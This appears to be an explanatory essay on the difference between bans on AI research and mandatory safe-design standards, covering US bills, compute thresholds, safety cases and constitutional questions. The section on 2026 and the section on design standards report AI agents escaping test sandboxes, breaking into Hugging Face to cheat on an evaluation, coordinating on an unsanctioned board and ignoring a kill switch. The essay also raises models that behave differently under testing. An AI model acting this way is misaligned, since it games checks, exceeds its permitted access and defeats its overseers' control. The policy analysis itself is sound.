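# Bans on AI research and mandatory standards for safe AI design: how they differ, and when a standard becomes a ban

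## What the dispute is about

A law on dangerous AI systems can ban an activity, whatever precautions people take, or set a safe-design standard, which permits the activity if the system, or the way its developer builds it, meets a safety requirement. In most fields the two are easy to tell apart. Forbidding nuclear power stations, for example, is different from requiring them to have containment buildings. In AI the line is disputed. Supporters of a rule say it requires safety, opponents say the same rule forbids research, and often neither side is misreading the text. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

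### One rule, two descriptions

Suppose a legislature enacts a single sentence: "no model may be trained unless its developer shows it can be shut down".

Supporters consider the demand modest because engineers routinely build off switches into trains and factory presses. A company that has a switch, they argue, may still study anything and train a model of any capability. Opponents object to the timing. The developer must make its case to an official before training, when there is no model to test, and training cannot start until the official accepts it. If officials never accept a developer's case, then even though the law does not mention a ban, it has the effect of one.

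Which of them is right depends on three terms that the sentence leaves undefined. "Shut down" may mean only that the company can cut the power to the computers on which the model runs. Every developer could then comply almost immediately, and the rule would change very little. It may also mean that the company could stop the model even after it had copied itself to somebody else's machines or begun to work against attempts to stop it. For a highly capable model, there is no accepted way to show that in advance. "Shows" could require a signed statement, a test by an outside laboratory, or something close to proof. "Model", unqualified, covers even a spam filter that a student trains on a laptop. The same fourteen words might therefore amount to a formality or to a general halt in machine learning, and people can argue about them in good faith without noticing that they have different rules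 in mind.

Real bills close some of these gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US Congress, would require the companies it covers to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut their systems down, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On that description, a company would not need permission to begin training, so the charge that the rule forbids research is weaker.

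Some people who talk of a ban are recommending one. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants a halt to all frontier development, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and would be unlikely to object to a rule because it stopped the work. Others dislike compulsory standards even where the work goes on. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, favors the voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, usually issues over a "prescriptive, top-down mandate". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, stands between these positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls deciding early in his career that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build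 it. Bans settle whether to build it and standards settle how, but a strict enough standard also settles whether, which is why the invented rule causes trouble.

### The stages at which a rule can apply

"Research" covers a great deal of activity, and a rule that stops one part of it may leave the rest alone.

AI research begins with ideas, in the form of papers, algorithms and mathematical results. A rule at this stage would limit what scientists may write and publish, which is probably what most people picture when they hear that a government wants to ban research. The next stage is small experiments, in which a researcher at a university or company tests an idea by training a small model on a few chips for some hours, then discards the model. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and only a handful of companies can afford one. A rule confined to large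 runs leaves the papers and small experiments untouched. The objection that it bans research still has some force, because certain abilities appear only in large models, and scientists who may not train or examine those models cannot study them.

After training a model, a company can use it internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders see little of this use. It has become contentious because companies now use their models to help build the next ones. At its extreme, this practice becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law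 to require 60 to 90 days, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and the company has also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. These measures delay training and the use of new models to improve later ones, but they don't take away any model that customers already have.

Public release is the stage that resembles ordinary product-safety law, because the developer has a finished product and wants to make it available to others. A government can also act much earlier, by restricting the supply of chips. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, one of several export bills in Congress, would permanently ban companies from selling their most advanced chips to Chinese buyers or giving those buyers remote access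 to such chips. This is a ban in the strict sense, but on supplying chips, so it would affect Chinese training runs only by making them harder to equip.

Legislators have begun to write these distinctions into bills, but they draw the lines in different places. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would override state laws on how developers build models but leave in force state rules on how people use AI. The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, covers several stages. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Under such a power, a company may carry on at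 every stage until the government finds a particular danger, whereas the invented rule would prevent it from starting.

### Training runs, thresholds, evaluations and safety cases

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and a training run sets them. The developer's software feeds the model a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this across trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Engineers call this phase pre-training. In later phases, including reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. These phases help turn a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Engineers do not write the model's abilities line by line, so the developer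 cannot tell from the design what the finished model will do. This is a large part of why a requirement to show that a model is safe before training it is hard to meet.

Lawmakers who want to spare the student with the spam filter usually reach for a compute threshold: the rule applies only to training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the number of operations *C* in pre-training is

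C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make each prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data needs roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the line of 10²⁶ that California drew in its 2025 law on frontier models. A student's model with 100 million parameters and two billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, a hundred million times less.

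A developer can calculate whether a run will cross such a threshold before the run begins, but compute is only a proxy for danger. Anthropic has proposed that regulators review their criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on capability instead, since dangerous models will probably require less compute over time, the technology news site The Decoder reported. However, developers can only estimate capabilities until there is a model to test, so a rule based on capability tends to apply later in the process.

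This kind of testing is called capability evaluation. The tester gives the model tasks that matter for safety and records which ones it completes. One example is ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reports that until July 2026, 198 of these problems had never been answered correctly by any of the company's models. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need before release. Evaluations are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Completing a task shows that the model has the skill, but a model that fails could still have it. The tester may have allowed too little time or supplied poor tools, or the model may have held back.

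A safety case is meant to fill that gap. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have long written them for their regulators. Under the invented rule, a developer might claim that its staff can stop the model within ten minutes at any moment of its internal use. That claim holds only if every copy of the model runs on machines the company controls, monitoring detects problems in time, and the model cannot disable the switch. The developer offers evidence for each condition, such as evaluation results, access records or the outcome of drills, and a reviewer looks for the one with the weakest support. If the law requires all this before training starts, much of the evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models, which may not behave as the new one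 will.

### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, with safeguards reduced to reveal their full ability. Agents got out of the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data, largely to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only at public release would have missed it. An off switch alone would not have been enough either, because an agent had first reached the internet without permission on 26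 May and OpenAI did not trace the break-in to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, aimed at AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks.

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to "pace" the frontier, or slow the growth in what models can do, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump replied two days later that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He has encouraged "self-policing" instead, and that month he signed a voluntary accord with six chief executives,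 according to the Associated Press. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and take control in January 2027; Trump had said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if they won, as NPR noted in *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026). Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 and 290 votes, as the podcaster Rob Wiblin points out, so a binding rule needs either the president's signature or a good number of Republican votes. Wiblin also cites polling in which four in five Americans, and almost as large a share of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. A legislator who reads those numbers may be willing to vote for a safety requirement but not for a ban on research, so both sides have a reason to fight over what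 to call a bill.

### Three questions

A bill's title is a poor guide to whether it is a ban or a standard. A rule with "ban" in its name may lift once developers meet a condition, and a rule written only in terms of safety may halt a project for years.

A standard that permits an activity but sets conditions nobody can meet in practice is a de facto ban. Opponents of the invented rule say it is such a ban. Whether they are right about any real bill depends on its wording, the stage at which it applies, and what developers can show.

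People also disagree about whether safety tools must exist before the law requires them. Some hold that a legislature should wait until engineers know how to build a reliable shutdown mechanism, or how to test for one, before it requires either. Others answer that companies will invest seriously in such tools only when the law sets a requirement and a deadline.

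## Bans, pauses and conditional prohibitions

What a ban would stop depends on what it forbids, whom it binds, how long it lasts, and what ends it. Proposals with nearly the same headline can differ on all four.

Bans differ in how long they last and in what ends them. A six-month ban on training AI systems expires by itself, while a permanent ban lasts until a legislature repeals it. Many AI proposals fall in between, because they would end after an event whose date nobody can predict. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban that ends on a set date or at a named event. Molecular biologists observed one in 1974, when they held off certain recombinant-DNA experiments while they worked out precautions. A conditional prohibition covers a whole class of systems and lifts only when a stated condition holds, such as scientific consensus that developers can build them safely. A government can usually end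 a moratorium by finishing a task, such as writing rules, but it cannot order scientists to agree, so a conditional prohibition may turn out to be permanent.

### Six proposals side by side

The best-known request for a pause is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They added that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and they wanted researchers to use the time to make existing systems safer and easier to understand. A laboratory that complied could still have published papers, trained models up to the level of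 GPT-4 and studied GPT-4 itself. The letter did not specify how to measure a system's power or set a maximum length for the pause. Nobody had to resolve these gaps, because no government imposed the moratorium and the companies went on to train larger models.

The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Both conditions must hold, so a developer with a flawless safety case would still have to wait if public support were lacking. The Statement does not specify who would judge either condition or what share of scientists would count as a consensus. All work short of superintelligence would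 stay lawful, though it is unclear how close to superintelligence a developer could come.

Other proposals would restrict computing infrastructure. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March and which quotes both appeals among its findings, would stop people from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Because the second test depends only on equipment, it would probably cover some scientific supercomputers too. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects and one of those laws expressly ended it. The subjects include federal approval of AI products before release, a share of the gains for workers, and data centres that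 do not raise electricity bills. Because no Congress can bind a later one, legislators could also repeal the moratorium without passing those laws. The act would not require anyone to abandon an experiment, but researchers would have to share the computers that already exist.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research while people kept access to today's safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence. The coalition would limit training with compute thresholds and verify compliance by tracking chips. The agreement is a conditional prohibition because it would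 hold until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. It is also the only one of the six that would forbid a line of research itself. An algorithm that trains a capable model with a tenth of the usual compute would probably count as dangerous research, even if its inventor never trained anything large, because others could use it to train capable models while staying under the thresholds.

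A working paper of October 2026 discusses another way to restrict training, inference-only chips. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Training also requires each chip to store the intermediate results of a prediction, work backwards through them to find corrections to the model, and exchange those corrections with thousands of other chips over very fast links. A government that allowed only chips lacking some of these functions could limit training without inspecting anyone's software. The rule would only partly limit training, because factories have already delivered millions of chips that can do all of the work, and inference-only chips could still do some of it. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which is inference. Researchers could still test finished models, since most evaluation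 needs only inference, but they would need older or exempted chips to train new ones.

The sixth proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has the most elaborate terms.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | What ends it | Research that stays lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, at first by their own choice | At least six months | The passing of time | Nearly all, including work on GPT-4 and smaller models |
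| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Unknown | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | All work short of superintelligence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with listed precursor traits; for a time, training or changing models at or above 10²⁵ operations | Any person or company under US law | Permanent, apart from the pause, whose length is unknown | Repeal; for the pause, a staffed department with safety rules in force | Theory, tests of released models, and training below the threshold if the model lacks the listed traits |
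| Data-center moratorium bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres; exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | Builders and owners of data centres in the US; exporters | Unknown | New laws that meet the listed terms and expressly end the moratorium; the export rule has no end | All research, on existing computers |
| MIRI agreement, November 2025 | Training above a set scale; dangerous AI research | The member states and everyone in them | Unknown | AI development that can proceed without catastrophic risk | Small-scale training, use of current safe systems, and research outside the dangerous class |
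| A rule built on inference-only chips, October 2026 | Making or selling chips suited to training | Chip makers and their customers | Depends on the law that adopts it | Depends on the law that adopts it | Tests of finished models; training on older or exempted chips |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* in The Standard. Both went to committee, and they will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to put the same measures at the top of their agenda on "day 1".

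The permanent part of the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, a term whose definition changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published before introducing the bill, applied the term to any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill three weeks later changed the wording to "exceeds" and "across most domains", according to the Orlando Advocate's reprint, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Current models arguably match people at a broad range of tasks, including programming, translation and examinations, so the earlier wording might have outlawed products already on sale. Both versions also cover any system capable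 enough to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. A system that was good enough at hacking or designing viruses could meet that test without being better than people at most things.

The permanent ban also applies to systems well short of superintelligence. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that it covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had earlier given the example of subverting shutdown commands. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*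 (Common Dreams). Some of these traits are very common if officials interpret them loosely. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and an agent that edits its own instruction file arguably modifies its functions. Under that interpretation, the ban would include models that people use every day.

The temporary part covers advanced AI systems, which the House bill generally defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this figure each year. By the formula for pre-training compute given earlier, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens. The threshold is a tenth of California's and roughly half of what the research organisation Epoch AI has estimated for GPT-4, so the pause would begin close to the level that the 2023 letter's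 signatories chose. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train a little further for a particular purpose) a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Customers would keep the models they already had.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. Opponents of the bill could therefore prolong the pause they object to. A president hostile to the department might leave its posts empty, or a Senate majority might refuse to confirm a secretary. A fixed end date would remove that risk, but a president who disliked regulation could then wait for the pause to expire.

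Neither The Standard's account nor the sponsors' release mentions an exemption for research. A university team could write papers, run released models and train small ones, but it could not fine-tune a covered model to study how deception develops, even if the developer had published the model's weights. Read literally, the prohibition on modifying covered systems would also stop a company from retraining a released model to repair a safety fault. An exemption for safety work would fix this, but someone would have to decide which work qualifies.

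Licensing would follow the pause, meaning that nobody could carry out an activity until an authority had approved it. Roll Call reports that companies would submit plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. On this description, the licence applies to release, since development requires only a submitted plan, although the department's rules could make that earlier step stricter. The Trump administration has taken the opposite course with Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard.

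Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions of the bill could receive fines and up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business for good.

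Under the bill, a company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would first face a moratorium, because it could not start until the department had its staff and rules in place. It would then enter a licensing regime, in which it would submit a plan, train the model while the department monitored for dangerous capabilities, and apply for approval to release it. If the model proved able to resist shutdown, the department would supervise the removal of that ability. If it proved to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction under a permanent ban that applies whatever precautions the company had taken. The bill therefore contains provisions that support both its opponents' description of it as a ban and its supporters' description of it as a system of federal oversight.

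### Defining a ban by outcome or by precursor

A ban on superintelligence forbids a result that developers cannot predict with certainty before a training run. They can often forecast quite accurately how well a larger model will predict text, but they cannot work out from that forecast when the model will be able to break into a bank's computers or run a research programme by itself. A company could therefore start a run in good faith and end up with an illegal system.

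To stay within the law, a company could avoid every run that might conceivably cross the line, but the ban would then in effect cover a wide and undefined range of work that its text permits. The company could also stop the run at intervals to evaluate the partly trained model, which helps only if the tests detect the ability in question. The criminal provisions make this choice harder. In American law, a person is generally reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose a company's own safety team puts the chance that a run will produce superintelligence at 3 per cent. An executive who approves the run cannot be sure whether 3 per cent is "substantial", and a jury would decide that years later. If supporters of the ban are right about the danger, a rule that takes effect only once the system exists may also come too late, because a system able to disempower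 humanity might resist being destroyed.

Some lawyers who support a ban want legislators to prohibit the precursors of dangerous AI, because a court would struggle to apply a ban on anything that might cause extinction. The law would list measurable thresholds and early capabilities. Exceeding a threshold or developing a listed capability would be an offence even if nobody intended or suffered harm. These lawyers think fines after an accident would not be enough, because a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business.

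Proposed AI bans are modeled on arms control treaties. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Each could check the other's compliance, at least approximately, from seismic records, and neither had to prove that a particular test made war more likely. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits states from holding any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, and it also imposes limits and inspections for listed chemicals and their precursors. Each member may still hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

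Numerical thresholds for AI would age much faster than a limit in kilotons. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations now would, after *t* months, take

10²⁵ ÷ 2^(*t*/8)

which comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two years and 1.6 × 10²³ after four. The secretary's annual adjustment could follow this curve, but each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the rule. A threshold on training compute also misses improvements that come later, as when a company lets a finished model reason for longer about each task.

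Lists of capabilities should go out of date more slowly, since a model that can design a pathogen will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. But they are harder to apply and may cover harmless work. A model that explains to medical students how nerve agents act on the body has some of the knowledge a poisoner would want. A carelessly worded clause on AI that develops AI could include software that engineers have used for years to choose the settings for training runs.

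The history of chemical weapons suggests that a ban should back up its specific list with a broad definition that covers what the list misses. Sanders and Casar have built their bill in roughly this way. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add them to its lists until 2019, the year after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England. The Convention's general prohibition had applied to them all along. Chemists can identify a molecule almost beyond doubt, but evaluators have no comparably reliable test for whether a model "deceives humans", so a list would be harder to apply to AI.

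### Objections to bans, and the replies

Some people who fear superintelligence do not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach".

Critics often start with the benefits people would lose. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he says he looks forward to "medical breakthroughs". AlphaFold gives his reply some support. This Google DeepMind system, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, took far less than 10²⁵ operations to train. But companies also hope to use large general-purpose models for science, and a pause would postpone whatever the next generation of those models might discover. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence altogether.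 Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, accepts that superintelligence could go "extremely right" as well as "extremely wrong", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He thinks that people should not take the gamble. Opponents can accept the danger and still argue that a delay lowers the risk only if researchers learn something during it, and that otherwise the world gets the benefits later and faces the same risk.

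The objection with the most political weight is that if American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not, the ban might only change who builds the dangerous system. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China. Supporters answer that the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence. Casar compares these with Cold War agreements in an interview that Grabien posted under the title *Dem Rep. Casar*. But the American pause would begin at once, while negotiations might take years or fail, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an agreement. The MIRI plan avoids this problem by starting with a coalition that includes China, but it depends on a bargain that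 neither government has offered. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, has asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

The data-center bill would use export controls to pressure other countries into regulating AI. From the day it became law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. The United States has no such laws yet, and probably no other country has all of them, so the clause would start as a nearly worldwide embargo on American AI chips. The embargo would slow many competitors, but it would also give Chinese chip makers a large market and American allies a reason to buy from them.

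Supporters of a ban can also cite competition as a reason for one. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so voluntary promises tend not to last. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who have each said they would favour a pause or slowdown if others did the same. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points to Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped that pledge for cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A law that bound every American company would solve this problem within the United States, but not between countries.

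Critics also warn of intrusive enforcement. A limit on training has little effect unless someone checks who owns the chips and how they use them, and a limit on research requires monitoring researchers. Supporters reply that the largest training runs need data centres that draw as much power as a town, so inspectors can find them easily, and that only a few companies can afford them. This is a good answer as long as dangerous models require such data centres. If the compute needed for these models keeps falling at anything like the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, inspectors will eventually have to check ordinary university clusters, and enforcement will become as intrusive as critics warn.

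Restricting research could also harm the safety work that advocates of a ban value. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, proposes banning the publication of AI research. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of the book's programme, points out that safety research overlaps heavily with research into new capabilities. For example, interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and understanding how a model works may also show a scientist how to make it more capable. Soares wrote in 2023 that he supported interpretability research but that researchers should keep it private where it could significantly advance the frontier. A legal ban on publication would turn that advice into a duty, and an official would have to judge in each case whether a result would advance capabilities too much to be published.

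### What the US Constitution may allow

The First Amendment protects speech, so American courts would probably treat a limit on publishing research very differently from a requirement to obtain approval for a product. They are most hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks a publication before it appears. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to let the government block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The nearest precedent for allowing prior restraint is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. A prohibition on publishing dangerous AI research, such as the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's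 book, would have to overcome the precedents against prior restraint, and its defenders would need to show a danger about as grave and specific as that of publishing a bomb design.

Computer code falls between publication and product. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Courts have not settled how this reasoning applies to model weights. People can publish weights as they publish code, but almost nobody reads them to learn an idea, so a judge might well give them less protection than a paper about the algorithm that produced them.

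A large training run looks more like conduct. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government can regulate conduct with some expressive element if it has a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more expression than it needs to. A compute threshold fits this test fairly well, since it applies to every large run regardless of what the developer wants the model to output. Challengers would cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the creation of information as speech, and argue that nobody can produce a model's answers without first training it.

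Approval before release has the longest record. Congress has required it for new drugs for decades, and federal courts accept that regime even when patients want a drug before the regulator has finished its review. The licensing part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act follows the same pattern. It is open to challenge because a language model produces text, so a company might argue that requiring a licence to release the model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but other courts may disagree.

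Two further doctrines, takings and vagueness, affect how legislators draft a ban. Under the Fifth Amendment the government must pay for property it takes, and companies might demand compensation for idle data centres or destroyed models. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around a lake was not automatically a taking, which helps the case for a temporary pause on construction. Courts have also let governments destroy dangerous property without payment, as Virginia did with diseased cedar trees in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Under the vagueness doctrine, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. A developer facing 20 years in prison could argue that nobody can tell when a system "exceeds human cognitive performance" in most domains, but could not make that argument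 if charged with using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model during the pause.

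## Standards for safe design

The burden a safe-design standard places on a developer depends on what the developer must do or achieve and on what the government does if the developer falls short. A legislature can combine almost any requirement with almost any form of enforcement, and people who argue over whether a bill is a ban are often looking at different parts of it, some at the requirements and others at the enforcement.

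### One hazard under three kinds of standard

Legal scholars classify standards by the stage of a company's work they regulate. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), separate a company's planning, its actions and its results. A process standard governs the planning, a prescriptive standard the actions, and a performance standard the results. The differences are easiest to see when all three are applied to a single hazard, such as an AI agent that works unattended for days on a company's computers and that somebody must be able to stop.

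A prescriptive standard specifies the safety mechanism a system must have. It might require every agent to check for a stop signal before each action, and require the operator to send that signal from a machine the agent cannot reach. An inspector can check this quickly by reading the design and testing the signal, and the company knows in advance whether it complies. The standard fails when the required mechanism is present but does not work. For example, if the agent has started copies of itself on rented machines elsewhere, the signal stops only the original. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* that an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch", got past several fail-safes and ran until staff intervened by hand. An inspector who checked only whether OpenAI had a kill switch would presumably have found the system compliant.

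A performance standard sets the result. Every copy of the agent must stop within a minute of the command, say, and the failure rate must stay below one in 1,000. The company may use any method, including one that no regulator has heard of, but somebody has to measure the rate. If an agent ignores the command with probability *p*, the chance of seeing *n* successful stops in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 0.05, which works out at

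n ≈ 3 ÷ p

or about 3,000 trials for a limit of one in 1,000, and three million for one in a million. A limit that sounds strict may also be too loose. If each of the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of ignoring a stop command, the chance that at least one would carry on is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash examined a case where a similar assumption failed in *The Law of the Test* (2017). Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A model that can tell a test from real use might do something similar without any engineer intending it.

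A process standard requires the developer to take certain steps, such as listing the ways an agent could escape a stop command, testing for them, writing a plan, holding drills and reporting failures. American food companies work under similar rules. They must identify the points where contamination could enter, set a control at each one and keep records. An auditor checks compliance by reading the documents and comparing them with what the staff do. The danger is that a company could comply by faithfully following a weak plan. Coglianese and Lazer think process standards, which they call management-based, suit fields where regulators cannot easily measure results and companies differ too much for one method to fit all. AI agents meet the first condition well but the second less clearly, since only a handful of companies build the most capable ones.

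Legislators must also decide how specific a standard should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that names the protocol a developer must use to test for dangerous capabilities. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable, and they suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would achieve its aims. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how companies apply them, and adding rules as regulators gain expertise.

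That advice rests on seven stated assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that somebody who rejects them might prefer more rules from the start. One assumption is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which probably depends on enforcement. A company that risks a fine for breaching a vague principle can take legal advice and go ahead, but a company that needs permission has to wait for an official to decide what "safe and secure" means.

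### Liability, audits, orders and licences

A legislature that chooses the one-minute requirement could enforce it in several ways. These differ most in what a developer may do before anyone knows whether its agent complies.

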